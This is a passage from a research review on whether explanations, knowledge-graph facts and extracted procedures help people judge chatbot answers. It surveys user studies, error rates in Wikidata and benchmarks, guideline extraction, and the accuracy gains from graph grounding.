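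Probabilities were less useful here because the model often gave a very high probability to a wrong answer. On the visual puzzles, the probabilities were more spread out. By contrast, *Engaging with AI* (2025) describes an experiment in which confidence levels led people to follow the AI more when it was right and less when it was wrong, while explanations barely changed how much they relied on it.

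A much larger experiment on similar questions did not find this benefit. In *Explaining Too Much?*, Fernandes, Buschek and colleagues (2026) gave 559 people ten LSAT-style problems. Participants saw either the AI's answer alone, the answer after a full reasoning trace, or the answer beside a summary of the trace. People who saw summaries trusted the system and enjoyed using it more, but did no better than people who saw the answer alone. People who saw the full trace did worse. All three groups considerably overestimated how well they had done.

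Cohen and colleagues used a rationale written to explain the answer to a reader, while Fernandes and colleagues used the text a model produced while working towards its answer, or a summary of it. The rationale may suit readers better. But Fernandes and colleagues had far more participants and preregistered their plan, so the 24-point gain from ChatGPT's explanations needs a larger replication before anyone builds a product on it.

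### Why the results differ

The results most plausibly differed because participants could check LSAT explanations more easily than explanations of visual puzzles. When an LSAT explanation describes a flaw in an argument, such as treating a coincidence as a cause, the reader can check it by rereading the argument. To check a written explanation of a visual puzzle, the reader has to picture the shapes it describes before comparing them with the puzzle. Cohen and colleagues suggest this as one possible reason for their opposite results, but they can't isolate its effect because the model and the quality of the explanations also changed between their studies.

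Other experiments mostly fit Fok and Weld's argument that explanations help only when they let people verify an answer. In Zhou and colleagues' study, students could check each step with simple arithmetic, and they found most of the errors. In Kim and colleagues' study, people could not check an explanation about an obscure fact unless they also had sources. In a fact-checking experiment in Sun's thesis, people saw explanations together with evidence. The explanations did not increase overreliance, and people often used the evidence to identify explanations that were persuasive but misleading.

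People also seem to weigh the effort of checking an explanation against the benefit. SmarterArticles summarises five experiments from 2023 in which Helena Vasconcelos and colleagues had 731 people work through mazes with a simulated AI. Participants accepted fewer of the AI's mistakes when explanations made checking easier or when participants stood to earn more.

That may be why so many people missed the contradiction about Brazil. Dividing 213 by 430 is no harder than working out the area of a bathroom, but Kim and colleagues asked participants to answer a question, while Zhou and colleagues asked theirs to find an error. Ordinary chatbot users are much more like Kim and colleagues' participants, so results from people told to look for errors probably overstate how many errors ordinary users would catch.

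Whether an explanation helps also depends on what the user already knows. Palod and colleagues asked participants before each problem whether they could solve it. People who said they knew the answer judged 80% of the AI's answers correctly with no explanation, and none of the explanations improved on that. People who said they couldn't solve the problem judged 47% correctly with the answer alone, 51% with a one-sided justification, 57% with a summary or with arguments for and against, and 59% with the full trace. These groups were small, and even 59% isn't far above the 50% expected from guessing. But it makes sense that an explanation does little for someone who already knows the answer, and gives only limited help to someone who can't follow the subject. People who thought they might solve the problem with more time gained the most from arguments for and against, with their score rising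 from 47% to 64%.

Some tasks are matters of judgment, with no source a reader could check to settle the answer. iStart's *AI explanations may do more harm than good* describes a study in which evaluators screened real entries to a competition for projects with a social purpose. Recommendations from a language model improved their decisions. Adding a written explanation made them more likely to follow the recommendations and less likely to challenge the AI when it was wrong, but did not improve their decisions further. A recruiter who reads why a chatbot ranked an applicant low is in much the same position as these evaluators.

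Another reason for caution in applying these results to current chatbots is that the AI was wrong 40% to 90% of the time in the experiments that reported an error rate. Today's best models are wrong far less often on ordinary questions. People who rarely see errors will probably check less, and the remaining errors may be harder to notice.

### Graph facts and expert procedures remain untested

No controlled experiment seems to have tested whether people catch more wrong answers when they are shown facts from a knowledge graph or the steps of an expert procedure. This is a serious gap, because the main argument for both proposed types of explanation is that users can check them.

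The most relevant study of knowledge graphs is small. In *The Role of Visualization in LLM-Assisted Knowledge Graph Systems*, Li, Appleby and colleagues (2025) built LinkQ, a tool that uses a language model to turn a question into a query. The user sees the query with an explanation, a table describing the entries and relations the query uses, a diagram of the path through the graph, and the results. Fourteen practitioners who had worked with both knowledge graphs and language models tried LinkQ on Wikidata and on a cybersecurity graph. The researchers included questions they knew the language model would get wrong.

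Even experts tended to trust the wrong results when the path in the diagram matched their own idea of how to search the graph, or when the written summary sounded plausible. Some thought up circumstances that would make a wrong answer right. Participants with less experience of knowledge graphs saw little value in the diagrams and preferred to use only the chat window, which is a bad sign for end users, most of whom have no such experience. More sceptical participants followed links to the original sources.

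The study had no comparison group and did not count how many errors people caught, so people might have caught even fewer without the diagrams. It does show that a visible path can reassure people who are well qualified to check it. But LinkQ's diagram shows the structure of a query, and two plain triples about an architect might be easier for a user to check.

Other work on knowledge graphs has not tested whether explanations help people catch wrong answers. Pusch and colleagues measured how often language models, not people, noticed faulty queries, and the factory study asked people to rate answers that were all correct. In the work on procedures, experts judged how beneficial PK-iL's rule-based explanations were, but nobody measured whether those explanations helped them reject wrong labels.

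An experiment could fill the gap by planting different kinds of error. For a knowledge graph, some paths would contain a false triple, such as one that gives Aalborg as Utzon's birthplace. Others would contain only true triples but follow the wrong relation, such as one that leads to the opera house's structural engineer. For a procedure, some forms would misstate what the patient said, and others would record it correctly but apply the wrong cut-off. Each participant would see the answer alone, with an ordinary justification, or with the path or completed form. Users who had a source to check would probably find many of the false triples but fewer of the wrong relations. Doctors would probably notice a misread patient more often than a wrong cut-off, unless they had the written guideline in front of them.

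## Are the facts and procedures good enough to rely on?

An explanation drawn from a knowledge graph or a clinical guideline can only be as accurate as its source. If a graph lists Aalborg as Jørn Utzon's birthplace, users will get the wrong city even when the system queries the graph correctly.

People who favour knowledge graphs and clinical guidelines argue that they are the best standard available. In *An Interactive Visual Paradigm for Knowledge Graph Question-Answering*, Ramkumar (2025) presents graphs as a defence against misinformation because they hold validated facts and let people trace how an answer follows from those facts. Sheth and colleagues make a similar case for clinical guidelines, which experts write and clinicians already use. Critics reply that graphs and guidelines are incomplete, go out of date and don't exist for most of what people ask. *Language Models sounds the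 Death Knell of Knowledge Graphs* (2023) argues that medical graphs take experts a lot of time and money to build and that language models make them redundant.

### How a graph can fail

A fact can be missing. If Utzon's entry has no place of birth, the query returns nothing, and the system has to either decline to answer or let the language model supply a city from memory. A fact can also be wrong from the start, like Aalborg, or go out of date, as when a country's president changes or a company moves its headquarters.

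A relation that is too coarse for the question is harder to notice. Utzon resigned from the opera house project in 1966, and Peter Hall took over as design architect and completed the interiors. A graph could truthfully list both men under "architect", and the query would return two birthplaces. Someone who asks about the architect of the opera house almost certainly means Utzon, who designed its shells, but someone who asks about the concert hall may mean Hall. The triples don't distinguish the two roles, and checking them would only confirm that both are true. To prevent this, the graph would need a separate relation for each role, or dates attached to each triple.

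### Errors and gaps in Wikidata

Wikidata, the largest open knowledge graph, has more than 120 million entries, according to *Diagnosing and Mitigating Semantic Inconsistencies in Wikidata's Classification Hierarchy* (Zhao and Takeda, 2025). Anyone can edit it, and Zhao and Takeda link some of its classification errors to this loose editorial policy. Nobody can check every entry, so researchers mostly measure particular kinds of error.

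*WiCleanData* (2026) reports about 6 million violations of Wikidata's rules on what kinds of things a relation can connect. Some are false alarms, such as when the rules flag the statement that *The Mask* is a notable work of Max because Max is a dog. The rules would also miss the false birthplace, since Aalborg is a city and people can be born in cities.

Andrade, Mille and colleagues (2026), in *Validating DBpedia Triple Sets for Natural Language Generation*, ran a similar check on DBpedia, a graph extracted from Wikipedia. The check rejects a triple that gives Baghdad as someone's occupation, for example, because Baghdad is a city. For 1,000 core encyclopaedia topics, an average of 86% of triples showed no contradiction, but only 13% were fully confirmed. For most of the rest, the graph didn't record what kind of thing the relation expects. These averages give equal weight to 12 subject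 areas. Geography supplied more than half of the triples and did much better than most areas, so about a third of all the triples were fully confirmed. Andrade and colleagues also built a filter that removes doubtful triples. At its best, 98% of the triples it kept were valid, but it also removed about a quarter of the valid ones, so making the graph stricter reduces errors but leaves more gaps.

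Outdated facts can be common in some parts of a knowledge graph. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) reports an audit of test questions on obscure Wikidata entries, in which about 75% of the questions on company headquarters had outdated answers. Wikidata still placed Roku, the streaming company, in Los Gatos, although it had moved to San Jose in 2019. For sculptures, the "creator" was often the foundry that cast the bronze, as with Giacometti's *L'Homme qui marche I*. The 75% covers only headquarters questions about obscure entries, so it isn't an error rate for Wikidata as a whole. But a user who asks about a small company has no way of knowing that headquarters data is often outdated.

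Obscure subjects also have the largest gaps. *Filling in the Blanks?* (Ripoll, Reeves and colleagues, 2025) describes a long tail of Wikidata items with little data. Recoin, a tool described in *SQuIREL* (2026), lists the properties an entry probably lacks. It could warn a user that an architect's entry has no birthplace, but not that a listed birthplace is wrong.

The critics' best evidence on coverage is a graph built from a language model's answers, with no expert writing the entries. In *GPTKB 2.0*, Hu, Nguyen and Razniewski (2026) started from one entity, asked the model for facts about it, then asked about the things those facts named, and so on. This produced 38.4 million triples on 1.6 million entities. In a sample of 1,000 entities, 36.8% were not in Wikidata. People checked 200 of the triples against the web and judged 94.5% true and 2% false.

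Extracting a knowledge graph from a model's own memory is inexpensive and surprisingly accurate, and it lets people inspect what the model can recall. But they still need an outside source to check whether it is true. If a chatbot recalls that Utzon was born in Aalborg and then displays a triple extracted from the same model's memory, the two will probably agree, but their agreement is no evidence that either is right.

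### Tests with wrong answers

The benchmarks researchers use to compare graph-based systems have similar faults. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Diagnosing and Addressing Pitfalls in KG-RAG Datasets*, checked more than 1,000 questions and answers from 16 benchmarks by hand. On average, 57% were correct. The rate was 52% for WebQSP and 49.3% for Complex WebQuestions, the two most widely used.

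Some official answers didn't fit the question, such as "2005" for "Where did Andy Murray start playing tennis?" Others were out of date, such as one naming Ollanta Humala, who left office in 2016, as the current president of Peru. Some answers listed only one of several valid possibilities, and some questions were too vague, such as one about what George Wilson does for a living, when several people have that name. Many of these mistakes came from the people or programs that wrote the benchmarks, so the audit does not show that half the facts in the underlying graphs are wrong.

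The audit changes what a high score means. RouterKGQA, the most accurate system in Yuan and colleagues' comparison, scored 89.7% on Complex WebQuestions. If only 49.3% of the benchmark's answers are sound, at least 40 of those points came from questions that the auditors would have faulted. This can happen because a system that queries an old copy of Freebase will return the same former president as the benchmark and get a point, while a system that names the current president gets none. The score measures how well a system retrieves what the graph contains, but users want to know whether the answer is true today.

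### Turning documents into procedures

Guidelines and policies are usually written as prose, and someone has to turn them into explicit steps before a computer can run them. In *PAGED*, Du, Liao and colleagues (2024) tested how well models do this, using 3,394 documents, each paired with a diagram of its procedure. One document describes a restaurant where customers can order dishes, drinks or both, which is an inclusive branch because they can choose more than one option. They pay by card if they can and otherwise in cash, which is an exclusive branch because only one option applies. The kitchen prepares the meal and the tableware at the same time, which is a parallel branch.

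The models of that time identified individual steps fairly well but rarely scored above 0.5 out of 1 on branches and on the links between steps. Ying, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Agent Procedural Graph Extraction with Structural and Logical Refinement*, later improved on this. In their system, a model drafts the diagram, and software simulates thousands of routes through it to find dead ends. Another model compares each branch with the passage it came from, and the first model then revises the draft. With GPT-4o, the system got these F1 scores on the PAGED test documents:

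| Part of the procedure | F1 |
|---|---|
| Actions | 0.78 |
| Exclusive branches | 0.83 |
| Parallel branches | 0.69 |
| Inclusive branches | 0.36 |
| Links from one step to the next | 0.48 |
| Links that depend on a condition | 0.36 |

Strict scoring explains part of the gap. A conditional link counts as correct only if both of its ends and its condition match the reference. If each of the three parts were independently right 78% of the time, the whole link would be right only 47% of the time.

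Branches are also harder to read. An action such as "submit the order" usually appears as a phrase in one sentence, whereas a branch depends on how several sentences relate. The restaurant document uses "if" for both food and payment, so the reader has to know how restaurants work to tell that a customer can have both food and drinks but can't pay the full bill both in cash and by card. Writers also leave out what seems obvious to them. *Automated BPMN Model Generation from Textual Process Descriptions* (2026) reports that models often invented a condition that the text didn't state, and sometimes missed error-handling steps that the text only implied. Many models also fail to mark where a branch ends and the routes join again, according to *Assessing the Business Process Modeling Competences of Large Language Models* (2026).

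Such mistakes can reverse a decision. Suppose a shop's policy says, "We accept returns within 30 days. We accept unopened software." The shop means that software must meet both conditions, but a model could easily treat them as alternatives. The resulting program would refund an opened game on day three because the customer returned it within 30 days, and an explanation giving that reason would be faithful to the program. PK-iL's rule for depression has a similar flaw, because meeting any one condition is enough.

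### What people and newer models make of a procedure

People don't always agree on the steps of a procedure either. In *Human Evaluation of Procedural Knowledge Graph Extraction from Text*, Carriero, Azzini and colleagues (2024) asked 24 people to extract procedures from ordinary instructions. The participants listed such different steps, tools and actions that the researchers concluded there was no single correct answer.

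In the main study, 180 people judged procedures that GPT-4o had extracted from instructions for fixing a rubbing door, glazing parsnips and planting a tree. The median rating was 4 out of 5 on every question about quality but only 3 on every question about usefulness. The average rating was 2.9 for whether the extracted steps would make the task easier than the original text. The half of participants who believed that a human expert had done the extraction gave slightly higher ratings on some questions. Participants did not have to carry out the procedures they rated. The researchers also left optional and alternative steps for later work, so the ratings don't cover the parts that are hardest for models to extract.

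Newer models seem much better. Chen and colleagues checked a sample of the decision paths that GPT-5.2 had extracted for their benchmark and found problems with fewer than 0.5% of the paths from 500 guidelines. This isn't directly comparable with the 0.36 for inclusive branches. A model did part of the checking, and the check looked for contradictions and unsupported logic in the extracted paths, so it could easily miss paths that GPT-5.2 had left out. The researchers had also excluded guidelines that consist mainly of flowcharts. The result still suggests that the older scores understate what a current model can do with a clearly written guideline.

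Expert review is still worthwhile because a small error can affect many patients. Deng and colleagues found that their model sometimes miscounted how many criteria a guideline required, and handled time limits less precisely than symptoms. Their headache guideline requires at least two of three features to diagnose migraine. If the extracted tree required only one, it would apply the wrong threshold to every patient, and each explanation would still look orderly.

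Even a perfectly extracted guideline can go out of date. Chen and colleagues note that guidelines differ between regions and change often as medical evidence develops. *Decision Knowledge Graphs* (2023) describes a system tied to the first 2022 version of an American guideline for a type of leukaemia. If a hospital still ran it today, the explanations would faithfully follow a four-year-old guideline, and a patient would have no reason to suspect that it was old. Displaying the guideline's name, region and date with each answer would take almost no effort and would let a doctor spot the problem immediately.

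### Marking where the evidence ends

A graph with gaps is much safer if the user can see the gaps. *OntoKG-EQ* (Nasir, Saeed and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that labels each condition as true, false or unknown. The system applies this test separately to the whole graph, to the facts recorded as support for a finding, and to the facts the reader receives.

For the opera house, the graph might contain both triples while the explanation shows only that Utzon was born in Copenhagen. The graph would then support the answer, but the explanation would not. Sun and colleagues measure whether what an agent retrieved supports its answer. Nasir and colleagues check what the reader sees, which is what matters to someone trying to verify an answer.

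They applied the method to hospital waiting lists in England, where the standard is that at least 92% of waiting patients should have waited no more than 18 weeks. In August 2026, 91 providers met the threshold and 441 did not. One other listed provider had no usable data, and the system marked it as unavailable. Software that filled the gap with a zero would have reported a 442nd failure.

In a separate test on financial data, the explanations for 2 of 21 findings omitted trading volumes that the findings depended on. Both findings had enough support in the graph, so checking the answers alone would not have revealed this.

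The method can't check whether a source is correct, and someone has to define the conditions for each type of question in advance. Nasir and colleagues also say that nobody has tested whether it helps human auditors. The basic idea is still sound, because telling a user "The graph has no birthplace for this architect" is more useful than guessing. An ordinary chatbot could adopt a simple version of it.

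### Do stronger models still need a graph?

A graph improves accuracy only where it is right more often than the model. If a system always follows the graph when it contains an answer, the change in accuracy is

$$\text{gain} = c\,(g - m)$$

where c is the share of questions the graph covers, and g and m are the shares of those questions that the graph and the model get right. Suppose a graph covers 60% of questions and is right on 95% of them. If the model alone would get 93% of those right, the graph adds 1.2 percentage points. If the model would get 30% right, it adds 39. With stale headquarters, where g might be 25%, a model that is right 60% of the time would lose 21 points by following the graph.

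Mandarapu and Kunkunuru (2026), in *Knowledge-Graph Grounding Helps LLMs Only for Out-of-Training Knowledge*, tested this with clinical questions. They gave four models access to PrimeKG, a public medical graph, for questions from MedQA, a set of medical exam questions. They then repeated the test with a graph of invented drugs and diseases, which no model could have seen in training. A third graph mixed 24 textbook facts with 80 invented ones. The table shows the weakest and strongest models:

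| Questions | GPT-4.1 nano alone | With graph | GPT-5.2 alone | With graph |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical exam | 71.3% | 72.7% | 92.7% | 92.0% |
| Invented facts | 23.3% | 98.7% | 21.3% | 100% |
| Mixed graph: textbook facts | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Mixed graph: invented facts | 22.5% | 100% | 31.2% | 100% |

No method of using PrimeKG changed any model's exam score by more than 3.4 points, which is within the margin of error. On four-option questions about invented facts, the models scored close to chance until they were given the graph.

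The pattern is convincing, but the study's title claims slightly too much. The models already got every textbook fact right, so the graph couldn't improve those answers. The exam questions may also have needed reasoning that a graph can't supply, even when the facts it returned were correct. Both researchers work for the company that makes the graph software used in the study, which might make readers wary of the positive results but makes the negative result on public data more credible.

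Models can sometimes get new facts right. For 13 drugs approved in 2026, the models picked the right use about 84% of the time without help, because drug names often contain clues. The ending "-penem", for example, suggests an antibiotic. The models almost always failed on pivekimab sunirine, whose name gives no hint that it treats a rare blood cancer.

Models also can't always recall public facts. Zhang and colleagues wrote more than 10,000 new questions from Wikidata, most of which require several steps to answer. GPT-4o answered 54% correctly on its own, 60% with the best graph search system they tested, and 85% when it received exactly the triples it needed. Most of the possible improvement therefore depended on finding the right facts. Current models probably recall more of these facts, but they will still lack obscure, recent and private ones, such as a hospital's own records.

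### More accurate answers and more checkable ones

An answer can become easier to check without becoming more likely to be right. Accuracy on the textbook facts was 100% with or without the graph, but a triple that cites a pharmacology handbook would still let a pharmacist confirm the answer in seconds. Critics who call graphs redundant because models score as well without them overlook this benefit. The benefit depends on the citation, though, because a triple without one is just another claim to check.

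Documents can provide the same benefit. In another test, Mandarapu and Kunkunuru put 40 new facts only in written sources and asked 80 questions about them. The models got every question right, both when the prompt included the relevant passage and when an agent had first extracted the facts into a graph and labelled them as coming from a source. The graph needed 40 calls to a language model instead of 80, because software could answer repeat questions without one. For one question, a user may well prefer the original passage, which includes context that a triple leaves out. An organisation that answers similar questions every day and wants to correct a fact in one place would find the graph more attractive.

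Written procedures can also make answers easier to check. Lu and colleagues run a guideline's rules in ordinary code, so the same patient details always lead to the same decision path. This would be useful even if the system were no more accurate than a good model.

Checks matter most for private or recent facts, where graphs add most to accuracy. The model has learned nothing that would contradict an error in these facts, and Jeripity Venkata found that models usually follow a false statement even when they might have learned the correct fact. The user of a hospital's internal graph may have no other source either. The organisation therefore has to check the facts before anyone asks a question, for instance by recording who entered each one and when someone last confirmed it.

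A path can also be harder to provide for multi-step questions, where users need it most. Ramkumar's tool, TRACE, produced valid answer paths for 84% of one-step questions but only 70% of three-step questions. A correct answer doesn't show that the model used the displayed facts, since Canedo's models answered many familiar questions correctly with the wrong graph.

### Requests with no graph or procedure

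Zhang and colleagues found questions in WebQSP that no graph could settle, such as "What to do today in Atlanta with kids?" Requests to summarise a report, improve a letter or choose between two jobs can't be settled by a graph either. Procedures have a similar limit, and *Decision Knowledge Graphs* acknowledges that its method suits only material that contains decision logic.

Critics may be right that such requests outnumber the rest, but nobody seems to have measured this. In Biswas and Lin's data, about three quarters of chatbot answers contained a checkable claim or a recommendation. That category includes both facts such as birthplaces and suggestions for a day out, and many of the checkable claims would not be in any graph.

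Defenders have suggested ways to handle missing facts, but they don't seem to have a developed proposal for advice, summaries or value judgments. Mandarapu and Kunkunuru's agent adds a missing fact to the graph once it finds a source, which works for a new drug but not for a matter of taste. Nasir and colleagues limit their financial system to five predefined types of question. That is a sensible way to build a reliable tool, but it leaves all other questions to the chatbot.

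The most natural extension would be to ground only the factual parts of a reply. For the day in Atlanta, a graph could supply opening hours, prices and age limits, and the chatbot could present its choice between the zoo and the aquarium as a suggestion. For a summary, the source is the document, so the user needs links from each sentence to the passage it is based on and a list of important points the summary leaves out, as in PaperTrail.

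A written procedure could also structure some advice. Someone choosing between two jobs might score each one for pay, travel and interest, and software could weight the scores and add them up without error. But the result would depend mainly on the weights. If the chatbot sets them, the explanation will accurately describe a calculation based on preferences that aren't the user's. The user should therefore set the weights, and a good explanation would show how far they could change before the other job came out ahead.
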